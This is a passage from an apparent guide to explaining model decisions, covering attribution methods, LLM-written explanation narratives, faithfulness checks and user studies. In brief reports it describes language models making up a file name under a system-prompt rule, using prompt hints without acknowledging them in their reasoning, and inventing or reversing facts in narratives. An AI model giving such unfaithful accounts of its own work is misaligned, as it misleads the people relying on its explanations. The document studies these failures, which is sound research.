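3. Extract the combinations that the surrogate uses and keep the strongest, typically about 200.

The resulting explanations reproduced the model's scores 15% to 25% better than attributions to single words or sentences did. Two hundred combinations are still too many for a rationale, so the explainer has to select from them.

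Many commercial interfaces return text without probabilities, so the explainer can't see how probable the model's answer was. If the model chooses between a few answers, the explainer can instead run each prompt repeatedly and measure how often the original answer appears, but this multiplies the number of queries. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes the closed model's answer and uses a small open model to calculate how probable that answer is after each change to the prompt. This requires many fewer queries, but the attributions then describe what affects the small model's output, and the closed model may respond differently to the same changes.

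*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a surrogate on the closed model's past prompts and answers. The surrogate learns which prompts and answers belong together, and a second network uses it to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the answer. Once trained, the second network needs no further queries. The researchers describe their results as observational, not causal. A prompt sentence could rank high because it shares a topic with the answer, so the method is better suited to choosing which sentences to edit than to proving that those sentences affected the answer.

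### Stated effects against measured ones

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared models' statements with attributions. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a financial licence would lapse. The researchers computed Shapley values for 250 cases per task, which took about 440 model calls per case for the loans. They labelled a feature's effect positive if the correlation between its values and its Shapley values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise.

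AlMarri and colleagues also asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The models' average agreement with the measured effects ranged from 25% to 50% when they weren't asked for reasons, and from 29% to 57% when they were. The models were often wrong even about their most influential features. The researchers suspect that the models based their answers on the everyday meanings of feature names such as "profit" or "liabilities".

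This is weaker evidence against self-explanation than it appears. The models were asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task", not on their own estimates, so a model could answer correctly while using the feature differently. The models were also small and only modestly better than chance at the tasks. Still, a bank that asked one of them which factors raised its estimates would have got a wrong answer about half the time or more.

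A model's self-written rationales can be more useful to a reader than measured attributions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares how much such rationales and attributions put into words each help a predictor. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that the rationales helped substantially more, probably because a rationale can state a criterion that applies to new cases, while a list of influential words covers only one case. It therefore makes sense to get candidate reasons from the model and test them from outside the model.

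### An order of questions for a model behind an interface

An explainer who can only send prompts and read answers could proceed as follows:

1. **How stable is the decision?** Run the original prompt about 30 times without asking for reasons, since the request may change the answer.
2. **What reasons does the model give?** Ask several times, both in the same conversation and in new ones. Ask which facts mattered most and what small change would have reversed the decision. Keep the answers that recur.
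3. **What might it have left out?** Add suspects such as the order of the options, an opinion the user expressed, or a name that suggests someone's sex. Ask about each one directly.
4. **Does each reason hold up?** Change one suspected cause at a time and run the new prompt 30 times. Also make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a sentence, to see how much the answers vary anyway.
5. **Do any causes work together?** If no single edit has much effect, change two at once. For a long prompt, hide whole sections first and then search within those that matter.
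6. **Is this one decision or many?** For a long series of similar choices, it is better to estimate revealed weights than to repeat these steps each time.

Suppose a model recommends flat A over flat B in 24 of 30 runs and gives the low rent as its reason. If the explainer raises flat A's rent, the model recommends it in only 9 runs. Rewording the description without changing the rent leaves the count at 22, so the rent clearly matters. But when the explainer restores the original rent and lists flat B first, the model recommends flat A in only 11 runs. The order of the listings has nearly as large an effect as the rent, although the model's explanation didn't include it.

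Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, though an interface may hide this text or show only a summary. When the reasoning is visible, it may still not explain the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used hints in their prompts but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces, and Karvonen and colleagues found behaviour whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. The reasoning is therefore another source of candidate reasons. An investigator can test candidate reasons by editing the prompt, whether or not the reasoning is visible.

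Hidden instructions are a more serious obstacle. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model made up a file name because its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, required a reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. A user who can't see or change the system prompt could test every word of their own message and never find this cause, because only the operator can test the effect of removing the rule.

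## Putting the evidence into words

By this stage the explainer has some evidence, such as a table of attributions, a rule, a verified counterfactual, or a count of how often an edited prompt changed the answer. The applicant or the doctor needs this evidence explained in sentences, which can easily overstate it. To write them, the explainer can fill in a template, train a model to write explanations, or give the evidence to a general language model and ask for a paragraph.

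### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills from the evidence. One template in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* begins "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and ends with the two prompt sentences with the highest attributions. The program can't insert a number or a feature that isn't in the evidence, and the same evidence always produces the same text.

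The template's fixed wording can still be false. "Mainly relies on" is true if the two sentences account for most of the effect, but the template would print the same words if they accounted for a tenth. The designer therefore needs several versions and a rule for choosing between them, such as using "no single sentence mattered much" when all the attributions are small. Every new kind of evidence also needs its own template, and the resulting text tends to be stiff.

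A cautious compromise is to have a language model reword the finished evidence. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-4o-mini receives only the features that the attribution method selected and must put them into one concise sentence without adding anything. The original and reworded versions contain the same evidence, so comparing them can show whether smoother prose alone helps readers predict the model's decisions.

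### Models trained to write explanations

Ehsan and colleagues trained a network to imitate how people explain their moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Sixty people played a version that paused for ten seconds after each move while they said aloud why they had made it. This produced over 2,000 explained moves, from which the network learned to turn the state of the game and the latest move into sentences such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

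In the first of two studies, 128 people rated these sentences well above explanations drawn at random from the players' recordings, but below the best human explanations. The second study compared a network that received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog with one that received the whole board. When asked which explanations gave them more confidence in the player, 48 people chose the whole-board version, often because it seemed to plan ahead, and 15 chose the other. But the researchers had found that a game-playing agent needed only a limited window to play well, so the preferred explanations could cite parts of the board that such an agent never used. The moves in the studies also came from human players, so the studies could not test whether the sentences were faithful to a machine's decisions. The results are good evidence that the sentences are plausible, which is what the researchers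 set out to measure.

Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, trained for faithfulness instead. They generated about 200,000 small artificial classification tasks from known rules, such as "If fruit color is red, then apple", and trained the language model T5-Large to recover each rule from a few labelled examples. Given 10 to 12 inputs and predictions from a real classifier, the trained model writes a rule in the same style. In the most faithful version, the model writes one candidate rule for each feature, starting with that feature, and a program keeps the rule that reproduces the most predictions.

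Because these sentences have a fixed if–then form, a program can apply them as rules and count the errors. Across three datasets, the rules matched 69% to 75% of the predictions they were based on, but only 51% to 61% of those on new cases. Ten examples seem too few to determine how most classifiers behave. When every method could query the classifier at most 15 times, MaNtLE was on average 37% more faithful than LIME and 11% more faithful than Anchors. However, that limit gives LIME only one altered case for each example it explains, instead of the usual 5,000.

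The user study is a fairer comparison, since LIME and Anchors had their full budgets. After reading MaNtLE's explanation, the 23 participants predicted an income classifier's behavior better in 46% of instances and worse in 19%. The figures were 15% and 38% for LIME, and 19% and 31% for Anchors.

Menon and colleagues also report invented content and errors with numbers. In one artificial task, the true rule had two conditions, but in the generated explanation the label "definitely" followed from just one of them. In another, a threshold of 1,014 appeared as 1,020.

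### A narrator and a checker

A general language model needs no special training. The explainer gives it the evidence table and asks for a paragraph, which researchers call a narrative. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a system that also checks the narrative and sends it back for correction. The models it explains are random forests, large collections of decision trees, that predict outcomes such as whether a student will pass an exam. The system works as follows:

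1. A program lists each feature's Shapley value, its value in this case, its average value and a description.
2. A language model, the narrator, writes up to ten sentences about the four features with the largest Shapley values.
3. An extractor, which is also a language model, reads the narrative without the table. For each feature it records the rank in importance, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and the value, if the text gives one.
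4. A simple rule compares this record with the table and reports any mismatch.
5. The narrator revises the text, and the check runs again.

The test covered 100 cases, 20 from each of five datasets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as extractor and reviser, 30 of the 100 starting narratives had at least one mismatch. That number fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100%, and value accuracy from 99.0% to 99.8%.

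Two aspects of the design affect how to read this result. The starting narratives were the worst of four sets from an older DeepSeek model, which left more room for improvement. The extractor that guided the revisions also produced the final count. He and Martens checked the reported errors by hand and found that some were the extractor's own mistakes, typically where the text ranked features with words like "slightly" and "minor". They didn't look for errors that the extractor had missed, although an earlier validation of a similar extractor had found none. When five language models extracted the information by majority vote, only one narrative still had a mismatch.

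Weaker narrators needed more explicit feedback. The basic system might report that the value for savings is wrong but not give the right one. When another component spelled out each correction, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 5 faulty narratives instead of 14. Longer explanations were also harder to get right. With eight features instead of four, Claude's rank accuracy started at 75% and rose to 94% with explicit corrections.

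He and Martens then added a language model that suggested improvements to the flow of the text. Claude's rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0% when a language model worded the corrections, with 28 narratives still faulty, and to 87.8% when a fixed program did, with 25 still faulty. In one credit case, the added model suggested moving a negative factor behind all the positive ones, which would make the text read better but break the order of importance. Part of the loss is therefore a matter of presentation, since a writer can group the positive factors and still state which mattered most. But the added model could also suggest reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense, which would make the text false, so any polishing should happen before the last check.

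### A perfect match with the wrong table

The check is reliable only if the table describes the model correctly. If it doesn't, a narrative can match every rank, sign and value in the table and still mislead. For the lender whose model used only income, the observational version of Shapley values gave income and postcode 0.25 each. "Your income and your postcode each raised your score by 0.25" matches that table, but the model didn't use postcode. Further rounds of revision wouldn't help, because neither the narrator nor the checker queries the lender's model.

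A language model can also explain another model correctly by luck, because its general knowledge happens to fit. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests for this by retraining models without the feature that a language model would most expect to matter. When a language model wrote explanations on its own, their faithfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.60, on a scale where random explanations get 0.5, while their fluency score stayed at 0.99. Much of the original faithfulness score had apparently come from general knowledge. A system that checked each claim in its draft with tools known to be faithful scored 0.70 before the retraining and 0.71 after.

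### What language models add

Common sense also interferes when the language model is given the correct table. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law-school admission. The decisions came from random forests trained on real datasets, though most of the consequences were hypothetical. Each narrative had to explain the three features with the largest Shapley values.

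| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative attributed the unfavourable decision to a factor that had helped the person. For example, one to five years of work experience counted in favour of every employee who had it, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

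Some narratives also misstated the facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote that employees with outside job offers "have had limited external offers", and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. Two other models wrote "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. This tended to happen when nothing in the table seemed to justify the decision. For a third of the students, all three main features pointed towards passing, but they were still due for remedial classes because the cut-off was a predicted 10% chance of failing. Instead of inventing a weakness, the models should have mentioned this strict cut-off.

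### Different narratives for different groups

These errors don't affect everyone equally. In the employment data, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o-mini therefore gave the most important feature the right sign for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees, but relabelling the younger employees as older left their accuracy almost unchanged (34% and 32%). The errors depended on experience, not stated age, so hiding people's sex or age wouldn't have corrected them.

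Other differences came from the protected attribute itself, even though the random forests had never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law-school applicants, but only 12% of white applicants, that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers changed the non-white applicants' stated race to white, only 10% received this assurance. The assurance was true, but it used up part of the 250-word limit. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt stated their race, and 28.0% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 wrote in a less positive tone to boys than to girls about the same kind of decision, and relabelling girls as boys removed the difference.

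Only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the prompt left out the protected attributes. With 100 cases per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences, and Van den Bulck and colleagues didn't test whether the differences affect how people understand or contest decisions. It still seems sensible to leave protected attributes out of the prompt and to choose a language model that rarely gets signs wrong. Leaving the attributes out isn't enough for a weaker model, since GPT-4o-mini replaced employees' values with invented ones more often when the prompt omitted them.

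### Causal stories and advice

A narrative may also explain why a feature matters or recommend what to do about it, and checking ranks, signs and values does not test these explanations or recommendations. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that explains predictions of whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Ordinary code writes the parts that list the main factors and the patient's measurements. A language model then writes an overall interpretation using these parts, the patient's notes, a medical terminology and a list of clinical thresholds.

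In the published sample, the interpretation gives fluid in the lungs as the probable cause of the patient's low blood oxygen, and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys and more respiratory support. The attributions don't support this, though it may be good medicine. They can show that low oxygen raised the predicted risk, but not what caused the low oxygen or whether treating it would lower the risk. The instructions also forbid any mention of attributions, so a doctor who reads only the combined paragraph can't easily separate the reasons for the prediction from general medical knowledge.

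A second language model scored 30 narratives generated from the same patient's data, giving them an average of 0.807, compared with 0.558 for a plain text version of the Shapley values. The two were almost equal in faithfulness (0.761 and 0.753), but the narratives seemed more plausible and useful and better helped the reader make sense of the case. No clinicians have evaluated the narratives yet. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the language model still added outside information despite strict rules, and that a smaller model sometimes listed two heart drugs the patient wasn't receiving. Readers can't be relied on to notice such inventions, as Zhang and colleagues found with explanations of robots.

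Highly rated explanations may not lead to better decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) examines this question for narratives based on Shapley values and describes them in its subtitle as "trust heuristics rather than decision aids".

### Two paragraphs about one flat

Flat A scored 0.70 against an average of 0.50, with attributions of +0.15 for price, −0.03 for space and +0.08 for location. A careless narrator might turn this into the following paragraph, with the unsupported clauses in bold:

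> Flat A scored 0.70, mainly because of its low rent **of €650 (a)**, **which leaves tenants more money to save (b)**. **Its compact, easily heated rooms also helped (c)**, as did its location **close to the station (d)**. **Adding a storage room would raise the score further (e)**.

- **(a) Invented value.** The evidence contains a price rating of 0.8 but no rent in euros.
- **(b) Causal story.** The attribution shows that price raised the score, not why the system favours cheap flats.
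- **(c) Flipped sign.** Space lowered the score by 0.03, and heating isn't an input at all.
- **(d) Invented detail.** The location has a rating of 0.9, but nothing shows what earned it.
- **(e) Unsupported advice.** An attribution doesn't show what a change would do.

A sound version is shorter on colour and includes the comparison:

> Flat A scored 0.70, while the flats in the comparison group averaged 0.50. Its low rent raised the score by 0.15 and its location by 0.08. Its size lowered the score by 0.03. These figures don't show how the score would change if the flat were different.

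The phrase "raised the score by 0.15" is exact here because the scorer adds up its terms. For the lender that requires both a steady income and a good credit history, the explainer should write that the applicant needed both, instead of giving each a share. If the landlord wants advice, the explainer can raise the space rating from 0.4 to 0.5, query the scorer again, and report the result: "With an average rating for space, flat A would have scored 0.73."

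## Checking a rationale before it is used

The corrected paragraph about flat A reports its attributions accurately, but the attributions could be unstable or wrong. Six checks can find such faults, ranging from a few more runs of the same software to an experiment with the people who will use the rationale. It makes sense to run them in order of effort, starting with the least, because there is little point in testing a rationale on people if its main reason changes from one run to the next.

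### Rerun the explanation

Because LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, the explainer should repeat the run about five times, each time changing the random seed and drawing new background rows from the same reference group. The rationale fails this check if its main reason changes, or if a factor switches between raising and lowering the score.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times per case with 100 background rows, a sample size common in the software's tutorials. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% to 97% of runs. Even on these datasets, two runs for one applicant, whom a model refused with high confidence, shared none of their top three features.

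The total distance between two sets of attributions usually looked small in these tests, but features with similar attributions can swap places after tiny changes. Suppose two features have true attributions of 0.08 and 0.07, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent and normal, 36% of runs will rank the two features in the wrong order. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the standard deviation, but 24% of runs will still be wrong. It would be better to write that the two features mattered about equally.

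Reruns also give a baseline for other comparisons. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained an income classifier before and after replacing people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands. In all six versions of the bands, SHAP's attribution for age changed more than it did between ordinary reruns, but LIME's did so in only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across reruns. Without the reruns, Patel could have mistaken LIME's random variation for an effect of the age bands.

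Retraining the model before each rerun takes more computation and tests whether the explanation stays the same across models, rather than for a single model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a replication with 50 models of breast-cancer data, in which two nearly identical measurements, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, swapped order in 48% of comparisons. Each ranking can be faithful to its own model. The instability matters to someone who wants to know what predicts cancer, or what will help applicants under a lender's next model, but it doesn't invalidate the explanation of a decision that a particular model has already made.

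Stable explanations can still be wrong, since a program that always printed "postcode" would pass this check. Hwang and colleagues found that a common shortcut, replacing the background data with a few cluster centres, made repeated runs much more alike. But for a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features in 89% of these explanations differed substantially from those based on the full background data, compared with 6% when the explainer used randomly chosen rows.

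### Compare it with another method

Applying a second explanation method to the same prediction can reveal that a reason depends on the method chosen. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Agreement was much higher for images divided into large regions, where LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top regions.

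Two methods can identify mostly the same important inputs but rank different ones first. In a credit model examined in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The language model that wrote the explanations received just the top four features, so switching methods could have changed the reasons it gave.

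Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and researchers and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, participants cited the method's theory or publication date, and in another third they said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the faithful one, and could lead someone to discard an explanation that had exposed a fault in the model.

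Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, suggest a better procedure:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, on the same scale, and divide the input into the same parts.
2. Compare their background data and how they fill in hidden inputs.
3. Rerun each method with many more samples to see how much of the difference is sampling error.
4. Treat the disagreement as substantive only if it survives these steps.

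Methods often give different values because they measure different things. For the lender that requires both a steady income and a good history, income had a Shapley value of 0.5 but a coefficient near 1 in a narrow LIME fit, and both numbers were correct. If the explanation covers only applicants with a good history, the score depends on income alone, and both methods give income a value of 1.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) automates this idea. It traces disagreement to two causes, interactions and dependence between inputs, and searches for a small decision tree that divides the data into regions where the chosen cause has little effect. For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the main split was between working days and other days, because the hour affects demand differently on each. One split reduced the disagreement between two measures of each input's effect to 30%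 of its original size, and a tree three levels deep reduced it to 4%. The method works less well when effects change gradually, because it may then need more regions than a reader can follow.

Agreement between methods is good evidence that an explanation isn't a quirk of one method, but methods that share an assumption can share an error. Agreement is also weaker evidence if a method would have given the same answer regardless. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 models of wine quality with similar accuracy, and LIME gave practically all of them the same top feature for every wine. The paper attributes this to a lack of variation in LIME's explanations and doesn't count it as confirmation that they were right. A model's owner can also deliberately build it so that explainers that work by changing inputs produce acceptable-looking explanations. An auditor therefore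 needs more evidence than the explanation itself.

### Remove the inputs it names

To test a rationale directly against the model, the explainer can replace an input cited in the rationale with a neutral value, query the model again, and compare the change in output with the effect of replacing a randomly chosen input. The rationale fails if the inputs cited as important have no more effect than random ones. Checking whether explanation methods agree doesn't test the rationale against the model directly.

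For flat A, replacing the price rating of 0.8 with the average of 0.5 lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.55. This fall of 0.15 equals the attribution for price, as it should when the score is a sum. For the lender that requires both income and history, removing income lowers the score by twice income's Shapley value because the two inputs interact, so the mismatch does not indicate a calculation error.

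The explainer should measure the score whenever possible, because the decision may stay the same even when an important input is removed. The other lender, for example, still approves the applicant without the income that supplied half the score. If only the decision is visible, the explainer should also remove the inputs named in the rationale together, since either may be enough on its own.

For a long text or an image, researchers remove the parts one after another, from most to least important, and plot the model's output. The curve should fall faster than when the parts are removed in random order. Its shape also depends on what replaces the missing parts, so a grey patch and a blurred one can give different results.

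More seriously, removal creates unnatural cases. A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange, regardless of what the missing words meant. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy by Hooker and colleagues called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the most important inputs from every training and test case, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls compared with removing random inputs. Because the new model is trained on incomplete cases, the incomplete test cases now resemble its training data.

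ROAR requires the training data and a newly trained model for every amount removed, so most outsiders can't run it. It can also reject a correct explanation. In the city where postcode and income always go together, suppose the original model used only income. A new model trained without income can learn the same decisions from the postcode, so accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR therefore measures whether the data contain a substitute for an input as well as whether the original model used it.

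For a single decision, the explainer can avoid unnatural inputs by substituting a realistic value, such as another applicant's income, and checking that it makes sense with the other inputs. A large change in the model's output then shows that the input mattered for that substitution. The rationale may still omit other inputs that mattered, so the explainer should also test some that it leaves out.

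### Plant a rule and look for it

An explainer rarely knows the true reasons for a real model's decisions, but can build a test model for which one reason is known. Sarpong and Commey recommend a test of this kind that Bastings and colleagues designed for text classifiers. For a lender, it might work as follows:

1. Add a meaningless code, such as "K7", to some of the training applications, and label all of those "approved".
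2. Train a test model of the same type as the real one.
3. Add the code to applications that the test model refuses. If it now approves them, it has learned the rule.
4. Explain these approvals and count how often the code is among the top three reasons.

A method that ranked 20 inputs at random would put the code in the top three 15% of the time. A useful method should rank it there in nearly every case where the code reversed the decision. The third step is essential because the model might never learn the planted rule, in which case a correct explanation would omit it.

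Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks, which Sarpong and Commey call necessary but not sufficient. One replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains a model on shuffled labels. In both cases, the explanations should change substantially. Guided backpropagation, a method that highlights parts of an image, failed the first check, so its highlights can't have depended much on what the model had learned.

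Finding one planted rule is weak evidence that a method can find other kinds of rule. A method that finds a single code may miss a condition such as "K7 and a loan above €10,000", because it would have to detect an interaction. The test rule should therefore resemble the fault that the explainer is worried about. Even then, real models often combine many weak cues, which are harder to find than one decisive code.

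### Ask people to predict other decisions

Unlike the checks so far, a test of simulatability involves readers. The explainer randomly assigns people to two groups and asks both to predict the model's decisions on new cases. Both groups see the original case and the model's decision on it, but only one sees the rationale. The new cases should include some that the model decides differently from the original, or people could succeed by repeating the same answer.

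Suppose each group makes 200 predictions, and accuracy is 60% without the rationale and 72% with it. The normalized gain used for self-explanations is

$$\frac{0.72-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.30,$$

so the rationale removed 30% of the errors. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{200}+\frac{0.72\times0.28}{200}}\approx0.047.$$

The difference of 0.12 is about two and a half standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.21. The rationale probably helps, but the test is too imprecise to show whether it helps a little or a lot.

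This calculation assumes 200 independent predictions per group. If 20 people make ten predictions each, some will be better at the task than others, so each person's answers will be correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+9\times0.1}$, or about 1.4. The difference is then less than two standard errors, and the same percentages would no longer be convincing. Using more participants with fewer questions each would make the test stronger.

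A rationale fails if accuracy stays the same or falls. The explainer should also look for individual cases where the rationale misled most readers. A rationale that passes conveys something useful about the model's behaviour, at least on cases like those in the test, but the stated reason could still be a stand-in for the real one, as postcode was for income in the divided city.

### Measure the decision it is meant to support

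Many people read a rationale to decide something, such as whether to follow a model's advice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) therefore values an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Its framework requires the researcher to list the possible actions, the possible states of the world, and the utility of each action in each state. These utilities belong to the person making the decision, so the method works even if the model has no utility function.

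In one example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease has a utility of 1, and an unnecessary one has a utility of 0. Not ordering a biopsy has a utility of 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease. In this example, 40% of patients have the disease, and a scan divides them all into two equal groups with risks of 70% and 10%. The best policy is to order biopsies only for the high-risk group. Physicians initially order them for 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group, and an explanation of the model's prediction changes these figures to 90% and 10%.

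| | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Best policy without seeing the scans | 0.50 |
| Physicians without the explanation | 0.54 |
| Physicians with the explanation | 0.57 |
| Best possible use of the scans | 0.60 |

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which take these values in the example:

- **Theoretic value, 0.10.** This is the gap between the best possible use of the case information and the best policy without it. If it is close to zero, no explanation can make much difference to the decision.
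- **Human-complementary value, 0.06.** This is the part of the best possible performance that an ideal decision-maker couldn't reach from the physicians' unaided decisions alone. In the example, such a decision-maker would simply follow those decisions and get 0.54.
- **Behavioural value, 0.03.** This is the measured effect of giving people the explanation, ideally in a randomised experiment. Here it achieves half of the possible improvement.

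Researchers can estimate the theoretic value before recruiting participants, and the human-complementary value from a pilot study in which participants see no explanations. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has the case information and the prediction, because the explanation is computed from them. It can help real people only by making that information easier to use.

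The framework has been applied to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the benefit may have come from people reading more carefully. Prediction tests would also benefit from a placebo control such as random highlighting. In the other experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information to people's own judgments, so a pilot study could have predicted the disappointing result.

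The framework needs cases whose true outcome is known, and someone has to choose the utilities. It is less suited to a refused applicant who wants a rationale to contest the decision, because a loan officer's accuracy doesn't measure whether the rationale helps with that. Better decisions also don't prove that a rationale is faithful to the model, as the random highlights show.

### Trust without better decisions

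The evidence suggests that asking people whether they trust or like a rationale is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions, although it would take much less work. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and let them revise each answer twice, first after seeing an AI's answer and then after seeing an explanation.

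| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation significantly raised confidence but not accuracy. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same puzzle a third time. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* raises the same possibility for clinicians. Their confidence also rose across three stages, although explanations didn't significantly change their trust in the model or their reliance on it. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by giving separate groups different kinds of help. Again, explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone.

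Explanations can also make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems that they mostly couldn't solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 participants, who each judged eight answers. The middle column below is calculated from the other two.

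| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their table supports this less clearly, because accuracy was higher in every group that saw an explanation. But with about 200 judgments per group, even the largest improvement, 6.6 points, is only about 1.3 standard errors. The most promising result is that people who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but a larger study is needed to confirm it.

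People may also use an explanation in place of checking the decision. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations, and eye tracking showed that they looked at them instead of the shift plan. Their confidence and their acceptance of the AI's suggestions didn't change significantly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), many participants hardly read the explanations, especially when the AI agreed with them. People can also give poor ratings to explanations that help them. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations improved performance but scored poorly on satisfaction and simplicity.

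Explanations do help with some tasks. When Cohen and colleagues switched from visual puzzles to questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test, explanations by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. People corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify.

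*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments. Some of these studies may have measured the combined benefit of the AI's prediction and its explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* separated the two and found that the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% when explanations were added. But only 34 of them improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

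## Which technique suits which model, and what is lost without a utility function

The right technique depends mostly on whether the model exposes named parts, a score or only a decision. The table suggests a starting point for each of eleven kinds of model.

| Model | What it exposes | Try first | Check that matters most | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecards and other additive models | Named parts that add up | Subtract one option's parts from the other's | Do the parts sum to the score? | Treating log-odds as percentage points |
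| Tree ensembles | A score and every split | Exact Shapley values | Compare the two versions of the algorithm | Credit shifts between related inputs |
| Neural networks on tables | A score | Sampled Shapley values | Rerun with new seeds and background rows | Averages hide interactions |
| Image classifiers | Class probabilities | Hide regions of the image | Fill the hidden regions in two ways | The map shows where, not what |
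| Text classifiers | Class probabilities | Hide phrases, or search for an anchor | Swap in neutral wording | Splitting up words that work together |
| Rankers and recommenders | An order, sometimes scores | Attribute the gap between two items | Does an edit make them trade places? | Explaining a score instead of a rank |
| Agents with component values | A value for each reward | Reward difference bars | Compare forecasts with later rewards | Components forecast rewards that never come |
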